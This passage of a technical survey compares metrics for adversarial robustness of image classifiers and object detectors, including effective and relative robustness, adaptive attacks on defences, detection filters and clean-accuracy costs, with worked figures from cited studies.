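They tested whether accuracy on ordinary, unattacked images (clean accuracy) predicts robust accuracy on changed images, such as blurred photographs or photographs from another source. They found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. They attribute this to models having different trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. These trade-offs may differ greatly even for two defended models with the same clean accuracy.

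A different selection of models can still show a linear relationship between clean and robust accuracy. Li and colleagues print results for 20 CIFAR-10 models from their leaderboard of 396. Calculated from those figures, clean accuracy explains about 81% of the variation in robust accuracy on the original test images. This is probably because the selection runs from early defences to recent ones, and the newer methods improved both scores. The comparison isn't exact, because the finding of no correlation concerned robust accuracy on changed images.

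The next table shows effective robustness for four of the 20 models against two baselines. The first assumes that every undefended model scores zero. The second is a straight line fitted to the 20 models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Against undefended models | Against the 20 defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, 2023) | 93.2% | 70.7% | +70.7 | +1.8 |
| Mixture of two networks (Bai, 2023) | 95.2% | 69.5% | +69.5 | −3.1 |
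| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal, 2021) | 88.7% | 66.2% | +66.2 | +5.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon, 2019) | 89.6% | 59.8% | +59.8 | −2.4 |

The attack and the models are the same in both columns, but Carmon's model goes from nearly 60 points above the undefended baseline to 2.4 below the defended one. The ranking also changes. Gowal's model comes third against undefended models and first against defended ones, because it reaches its robust accuracy from a lower clean accuracy. Bai's mixture drops from second to last. Both rankings are correct for their baselines, so a paper that reports effective robustness without listing its reference models leaves the measure only partly defined.

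Training data causes a similar problem. When Miller and colleagues classified animals in camera-trap photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on those photographs. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses comparisons between models trained on different data. A model that has already seen images like those in the test may rise above the line because of that exposure rather than because of a robust design.

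### Predicting one attack from another

Li and colleagues found a better predictor than clean accuracy. They define adversarial effective robustness as

robust accuracy on new data − β(robust accuracy on the original data),

with β fitted to defended models. Both scores are now accuracies under attack. For most changes in the images, the R² of this fit was above 0.9. Croce and colleagues had also observed a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on its variations.

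This version measures only whether a model's robustness to a known attack carries over to new images better than usual. If a defence raises robust accuracy on both sets of images by the typical amounts, the model moves along the line and its adversarial effective robustness stays at zero, however useful the defence may be.

The same approach can use a model's performance under one attack to predict its performance under a second attack on the same images. The predictions were better when the attacks were similar. R² was above 0.7 when the second attack allowed larger pixel changes or measured their size differently. For CIFAR-10 models defended against small pixel changes, it was close to zero when the second attack was StAdv, which bends the image slightly, or LPA, which uses a neural network to limit how different the image looks.

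An R² of zero means the predictor explains none of the variation in scores, so the fitted line is flat and the baseline is the average score. Subtracting that average from every model's score doesn't change how the models rank under attack. The ranking also stays the same when every reference model scores zero.

Some models did much better against unfamiliar attacks than would be expected from their ordinary robust accuracy. A network trained with a method called HE ranked 70th on Li and colleagues' leaderboard for robust accuracy under the familiar attack, at 53.8%. It averaged 46.2% across six unfamiliar attacks, while the top-ranked model averaged 35.8%. Li and colleagues reported an adversarial effective robustness of 16.2 points for HE, compared with 10.7 for another method, MMA.

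These are useful leads, but high effective robustness can also come from an attack that works badly on one defence. Pintor and colleagues found a sign of attack failure on a model trained with MMA, which is a reason to run stronger versions of the six attacks before crediting the defence.

Li and colleagues also mark adversarial effective robustness as invalid for three models whose robust accuracy is close to zero. One of them, CARD-Deck, is a leading method for handling blur, noise and similar corruptions. Without an attack, its accuracy on changed images was 5.4 points above the line, but its robust accuracy on the original images was 1.0%.

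### What refitting removes

The baseline applies only to one attack with one set of limits. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage under one degree of natural change may disappear when the change is only slightly stronger. Attackers can also vary their limits, so researchers would have to attack all the reference models again at every setting they want to report.

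One advantage of refitting the baseline is that it removes from the score the part of an attack's strength that affects all models equally. If a new attack lowers every model's accuracy by 10 points more than the old one did, fooling rates rise even though the models are the same. The refitted baseline also falls by 10 points, so effective robustness does not change.

The failures that an attack misses also cancel out if they are equal for all models. If an attack misses 5 points' worth of failures on every model, both the measured accuracy and the baseline are 5 points too high. But if it misses 40 points' worth on one unusual defence and none on the reference models, that defence's effective robustness is overstated by 40 points. Fitting a baseline therefore doesn't replace the checks for a broken attack, and it can make a wrong result look better founded than it is.

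Refitting the line for each attack also doesn't cancel the differences between attacks that change the ranking of models. If one attack is especially damaging to a particular design, models of that design fall below the line for that attack and may rise above it for the next. Refitting removes the attack effect and the part of the model effect that clean performance predicts, but leaves the interaction between attack and model. I think this makes effective robustness more a measure of the model than the fooling rate is, but only where a line fits well, which it often doesn't under strong attacks.

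### Object detectors

The survey's proposal concerns object detectors, for which mAP takes the place of accuracy. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, calculated effective robustness for detectors, but for natural changes in the images. They collected 6,782 pictures of the usual COCO objects in six unusual forms, including sketches, cartoons, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. They fitted a line to 11 classic detectors and defined

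effective robustness = mAP on the new pictures − 0.45 × mAP on COCO.

This formula has no constant term, so a detector scores above zero exactly when it keeps more than 45% of its clean mAP. Checking whether a detector is above the baseline is therefore the same as checking whether its mAP drops by less than 55%. The table gives some of their results, with the share of clean mAP kept calculated from the two scores.

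| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP on COCO-O | Share kept | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | 43.9% | −0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | 54.6% | +4.33 |
| DeTR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 40.7% | −1.82 |
| SSD | 42.0 | 18.7 | 44.5% | −0.18 |
| RobustDet, a defended detector compared with SSD | 31.0 | 13.7 | 44.2% | −0.28 |

Faster R-CNN's results varied greatly with its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. DeTR fell below the line, although it had looked relatively robust under the survey's attacks. RobustDet, which trains on adversarial images, scored 5 points lower than SSD on the new images, but nearly all of that gap came from its lower clean mAP, so its effective robustness was almost the same.

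RobustDet's developers trained it to resist attacks, which these results don't measure. Measuring that would require attacking a group of ordinary detectors and fitting a new line, because there is no reason to expect the slope of 0.45 for sketches and tattoos to hold for adversarial noise. Eleven detectors is also a small sample, so differences as small as the 0.10 points between SSD and RobustDet are probably within the error of the fit.

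Nguyen and colleagues compare eight attacks on only two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. A line with a slope and a constant fits any two points exactly, so both detectors would have an effective robustness of zero under every attack. Their transfer tests on 26 detectors are a more promising source for a baseline. Transfer attacks usually leave detectors with much of their mAP, which avoids the problem of scores at zero, but the relationship between clean and attacked mAP might still not be linear near the surrogate. Plotting attacked mAP against clean mAP for the undefended detectors would show whether the adaptation is as ready as the survey suggests.

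## Comparing a model with and without a defence

Effective robustness compares a model with a trend line. Relative robustness, the last of the survey's three measures of model robustness, compares it with one other model. Taori and colleagues introduced the two measures together. If f is an ordinary model and f′ is the same model with a defence, then

relative robustness of f′ = accuracy of f′ on changed images − accuracy of f on changed images.

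When an attacker makes the changes, both scores are accuracies under attack. A classifier that scores 20% under attack without a defence and 45% with one has a relative robustness of 25 points.

Nguyen and colleagues extend the definition of relative robustness to any two models. Used this way, it no longer measures the effect of a defence and only ranks the models by their performance under attack. In their EBAD test with ten queries, for example, Faster R-CNN would have a relative robustness of 3.9 points over YOLOv3, although neither detector has a defence.

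If the success rate is one minus the accuracy under attack, relative robustness in its original sense is the amount by which the defence lowers the success rate. The survey therefore lists the success rate under attack strength and the difference between two success rates under model robustness. This is reasonable as long as the attacks with and without the defence are equally good, because the difference then comes from the defence.

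### When the two measures disagree

Taori and colleagues added relative robustness because a defence can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on ordinary and changed images. They think a useful defence should score above zero on both kinds of robustness.

The two are linked by simple algebra. Let c be the clean accuracy without the defence, c′ the clean accuracy with it, and β the baseline. Then

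effective robustness of f′ = relative robustness of f′ + [β(c) − β(c′)] + effective robustness of f.

The term in brackets adjusts for lost clean accuracy. When a defence lowers a model's accuracy on clean images, the baseline also predicts lower accuracy on attacked images, and that predicted drop is added to the model's effective robustness.

The two ResNet-50 networks from the comparison under four weak attacks show the size of this allowance. Adversarial training raised average accuracy under attack from 21.2% to 56.3%, a relative robustness of 35.1 points. It also reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 57.9%, which lowered the baseline by 12.1 points. The ordinary network was 3.4 points below its own baseline, so the effective robustness of the adversarially trained network is 35.1 + 12.1 − 3.4 = 43.8 points, as given earlier. More than a quarter of this comes from the lower baseline.

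Adversarial training clearly helped there, but on natural video frames the allowance can change whether it appears to help. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one of the two video sets, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the line but −8.5 points in relative robustness. On the other set, YTBB-Robust, the averages were +4.9 and −0.7. The relative robustness averages cover only ResNet-50 models, so the paired figures aren't strictly comparable.

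A few models pass both tests. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Taori and colleagues found no model with both high effective robustness and high relative robustness.

When a strong white-box attack reduces every undefended model's score to zero, relative robustness and effective robustness no longer conflict, because both equal the defended model's performance under attack. But neither reflects the clean performance lost by adding the defence.

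### Which attack the defended model faces

Measuring relative robustness requires a score under attack for each model, so researchers have to choose how to attack each one. The option that takes the least work is to make altered images against the undefended model and show them to both. This can greatly overstate the gain from the defence, even though both models see the same images, as in this invented example.

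| Altered images | Undefended model | Defended model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made against the undefended model | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Made against each model separately | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

The first row compares a white-box attack on one model with a transfer attack on the other. The 45% is valid for an attacker who has access only to the old model. But a fair comparison under that threat model would also use a transfer attack on the undefended model, and that model would then probably score above 20%.

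In terms of the attack's shortfall, the failures that an attack misses,

measured gain = gain in worst-case accuracy + shortfall on the defended model − shortfall on the undefended model.

Standard attacks usually have a small shortfall on undefended models, so most errors make the defence's gain look larger than it is. In the example, the reused images have a shortfall of at least 21 points on the defended model, because another attack lowered its accuracy to 24%.

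*SABER* (2025) presents an attack that inserts an adversarial object into driving scenes. It optimises the object on the standard version of the detector BEVDet, then tests it on an adversarially trained version. The defended detector still did much worse than on clean scenes, which is good evidence for the attack because it worked without access to that detector. If the detector had performed well, the test would have been weak evidence for the defence, because the object was not optimised against it. *IPG* (2025), which trains detectors to resist patches, instead runs a new attack on the defended detector and uses the result to judge its inherent robustness.

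In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made patches to hide people from the detector YOLOv10, trained the detector on images with those patches, and then made new patches against the hardened detector. They repeated this cycle several times. Every hardened detector did better than the original against the first patches. Later patches did more damage on average, and hardening only partly restored performance against them. In some runs, training on only the newest patches also weakened protection against earlier ones.

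Any patch lowers a detector's performance partly because it covers some of the person. Bayer and colleagues measured this effect with plain grey patches, which lowered the original detector's average precision from 0.59 to 0.52. They then measured each adversarial patch's effect relative to the grey-patch score. Without this step, a defence that helps the detector find partly hidden people could appear to protect against adversarial patterns.

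### Adapted attacks

Attacking the defended model directly isn't always enough to measure its robustness, because many defences interfere with the attack's search. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model.

Such attacks have often reduced published gains in robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many defences had merely made gradients useless to the attacker. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke another group of defences, including ME-Net, which had only low robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that stronger attacks later broke almost all published defences of this type. The main exceptions are adversarial training and methods with provable or probabilistic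 guarantees.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues examined a defence that makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, collects predictions from many layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. They first ran AutoAttack, and their results matched those of the defence's developers. They then adapted a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), in stages. The table gives accuracies on 100 test images from each of two datasets, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255.

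| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replacing CrossMax with a simple average while making the images | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

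An undefended network scores about zero at this limit, so these accuracies roughly equal the defence's relative robustness. On CIFAR-10, relative robustness falls from about 62 points to 11. None of the techniques was new. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues warn that running a standard tool such as AutoAttack "is not sufficient" for judging a defence.

The paper also gives AutoAttack's success rate on CIFAR-100 as 52% and its own adapted attack's as more than 85%. Both figures include images that the classifier usually got wrong without an attack. The fooling rates would be about 25% and 79% over only the images it first got right, so the adapted attack's advantage is larger than in the published rates.

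The adapted attack needs checking too. The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its own pixel limit of 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort, who helped develop the defence, measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model and a correctly limited attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues corrected the error, and the table shows their new results. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

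This kind of mistake makes a defence look worse than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look better. Both errors affect the defended model's score much more than the undefended model's, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel them.

A small change to the attack is sometimes enough to remove a defence's apparent benefit. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested RobustDet, the defended version of the SSD detector that also appeared in the COCO-O comparison. Its developers had reported an average precision of 41.5 under an attack on the detector's classification loss. Li, Chen and Hu used the released code and model with the same pixel limit, and changed only the size of each attack step, from the whole limit to a quarter of it. RobustDet's score fell to 0.7, while an undefended SSD scored 1.3, giving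 RobustDet a relative robustness of −0.6 points.

RobustDet's component for distinguishing clean images from attacked ones worked only on large alterations, so an attack that took several small steps got past it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (August 2026) does not reflect this correction and still credits RobustDet with higher scores than the adversarial training method MTD on both clean and attacked images. In the retest, MTD scored 19.6 under the same small-step attack.

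Papers from 2025 and 2026 on purification, which cleans an image before the model classifies it, give more weight to adaptive attacks than earlier work did, but these attacks are still hard to run. *NADD* (2026) cleans images with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. It uses the term "robust accuracy" only for results under adaptive attacks and averages gradients over 20 random runs. Where full gradients are impossible to compute, it uses an approximation that it acknowledges is inexact.

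*CLIPure* (2025) shows that an attack described as adaptive can still miss a defence's weakness. Its developers designed an attack that was meant to pass gradients through the whole purification process, but their software didn't build the second-order gradients this required. They first blamed the attack's lack of effect on randomness. They note that a black-box attack could have exposed the error by outperforming the white-box one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also warns that randomness can give a false impression of robustness. It cites a full-gradient evaluation in which the estimated robustness of diffusion-based purification was about 47%, so a careful attack doesn't always eliminate a defence's gain.

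The same mistake is possible with language models, since a defence that stops a fixed list of old jailbreaks may fail against an attacker who rewrites them to get around it.

### Filters in front of the model

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to reject attacked inputs before it answers. Lorenz and colleagues measure what remains of an attack as

success rate under detection = false negative rate of the filter × attack success rate.

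In one test on CIFAR-10, an attack called BIM fooled the classifier on 99.37% of images, and a filter that examined only the images missed 8.00% of them. The success rate under detection was the product of these two rates, 7.95%.

In this comparison, the false negative rate describes the defence, but it still depends on the attack. As noted earlier, a filter of this type missed far more of DeepFool's images than of AutoAttack's. A filter therefore has no single false negative rate, just as a classifier has no single fooling rate.

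When the false negative rate is measured over all attacked images, the formula is correct only if the filter misses successful and failed attacks equally often. Suppose 50 of 100 altered images fool the model and the filter misses 10 of the 100. The formula gives 50% × 10% = 5%. But if larger alterations are more successful and easier to detect, perhaps only one of the ten missed images fools the model, and the true rate is 1%. The problem disappears when success rates are near 100%, as in most of the results from Lorenz and colleagues.

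The choice of attack matters as much when testing a filter as when testing other defences. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained a filter on adversarial examples and reduced the fooling ratio to between about 0.05 and 0.08, lower than adversarial training did. The test examples came from attacks on other training runs, so they were not designed to evade that filter. An attacker who knows about the filter would try to fool both it and the model.

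A low success rate under detection is also easy to achieve if false alarms don't count. A filter that rejects every image has a false negative rate of zero, and no attack can succeed against it. On small ImageNet pictures attacked with DeepFool, one filter in the tables from Lorenz and colleagues missed only 0.33% of attacked images, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.59%. Together, these figures imply a precision of about 50%. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the filter was rejecting nearly all the clean ones too. Lorenz and colleagues print an asterisk instead of a success rate for this case.

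False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory, where attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked, and a filter misses 5% of attacked images and rejects 2% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 attacked ones and rejects 1,998 clean ones, so about 95% of its alarms are false. A 2% rejection rate is not very bad, but for a busy service it could still mean thousands of rejected customers a day. *Shapes are not enough* argues, by contrast, that clean performance would suffer only if the filter were very bad at recognising clean inputs.

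### What the defence costs on clean images

Adversarial training has no false alarms, but it usually lowers performance on clean images. Relative robustness ignores this cost, so the change in clean performance has to be reported next to it. For classifiers, the two numbers together show when a defence pays off on average. If a share q of images is attacked, the defended model has the higher overall accuracy when

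q > clean loss / (clean loss + relative robustness).

For the two ResNet-50 networks, the clean loss is 18.2 points and the relative robustness is 35.1 points, so the break-even share is about 34%. Few services face that many attacks, but an operator may still prefer the defended network if mistakes under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones, as they would for a car or a face-recognition lock.

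How much accuracy a detector loses through adversarial training depends on how well researchers carry out the training. Most adversarially trained detectors start with a backbone trained only on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu started with one already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table compares both methods with undefended versions of the same detectors on COCO, with a pixel limit of 4/255. It gives the changes in points of average precision, calculated from the published scores.

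| Detector | Clean change, usual backbone | Relative robustness, usual backbone | Clean change, robust backbone | Relative robustness, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | −21.0 | +18.5 | −12.9 | +25.4 |
| FCOS | −25.3 | +16.3 | −14.3 | +23.8 |
| DN-DETR | −17.1 | +18.2 | −12.8 | +27.5 |

The robust backbone gives a larger gain with a smaller downside for all three detectors. Relative robustness alone would show only half of this improvement.

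### A detector from 2026

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) provide enough data to calculate several measures for the same defence. They trained one SSD detector in the ordinary way and another with MTD, which adds training images altered to increase the detector's classification or box-position errors. They then ran six white-box attacks on each detector, using Pascal VOC photographs and limiting the overall size of the alteration. The scores are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

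| Images | SSD | SSD with MTD | Difference | Percentage drop with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.7 | 64.1 | −14.6 | – |
| Attack on classification | 0.8 | 16.8 | +16.0 | 73.8% |
| Attack on box position | 1.7 | 33.3 | +31.6 | 48.0% |
| DAG | 0.0 | 15.1 | +15.1 | 76.4% |
| TOG, adding false objects | 0.7 | 32.6 | +31.9 | 49.1% |
| TOG, hiding objects | 0.9 | 33.1 | +32.2 | 48.4% |
| TOG, changing labels | 0.5 | 38.4 | +37.9 | 40.1% |

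Relative robustness is the difference in score on attacked images. It is positive under every attack, with a mean of 27.5 points, but it ranges from 15.1 to 37.9 points, so it still depends on the attack even after subtracting the undefended score. In the worst case over these six attacks, the gain is 15.1 points, about the same as the loss on clean images.

Effective robustness needs a baseline from a group of ordinary detectors, and the study includes only one with this training. If other undefended detectors also score near zero, as SSD does, the two measures give nearly the same value.

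The study also combines two defences, so the choice of comparison matters. Lébé and colleagues built SLipSSD, a version of SSD whose layers limit how much a small change in the image can affect the output, and then trained it with MTD. Under the label-changing attack, the combination scored 53.7, which is 53.2 points more than plain SSD, 40.1 more than SLipSSD without MTD, and 15.3 more than SSD with MTD. Each difference is a correct relative robustness, but the first measures the effect of both defences, the second the effect of adding MTD, and the third the effect of adding the new layers. Under the attack on classification, the new layers made the MTD-trained detector 3.6 points worse.

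Papers on new defences often compare them with older ones. *PBCAT* (2025), for example, reports that an FCOS detector trained with its method reached an average precision of 58.0 under a patch attack, 28.1 points more than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. Because ordinary adversarial training is itself a defence, the 28.1 points don't measure the gain over an undefended detector.

The defence's effect on clean-image scores also varies with the task. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, SLipSSD without MTD scored 80.0 on clean images against 79.8 for SSD, and its relative robustness was between 30.9 and 46.3 points. On Pascal VOC, the same design lost 13.6 points on clean images. Its relative robustness there under the label-changing attack fell from 38.8 points at an attack limit of 3 to 13.1 points at a limit of 5, because SSD was already near zero at the lower limit and raising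 the limit mostly reduced the defended detector's score.
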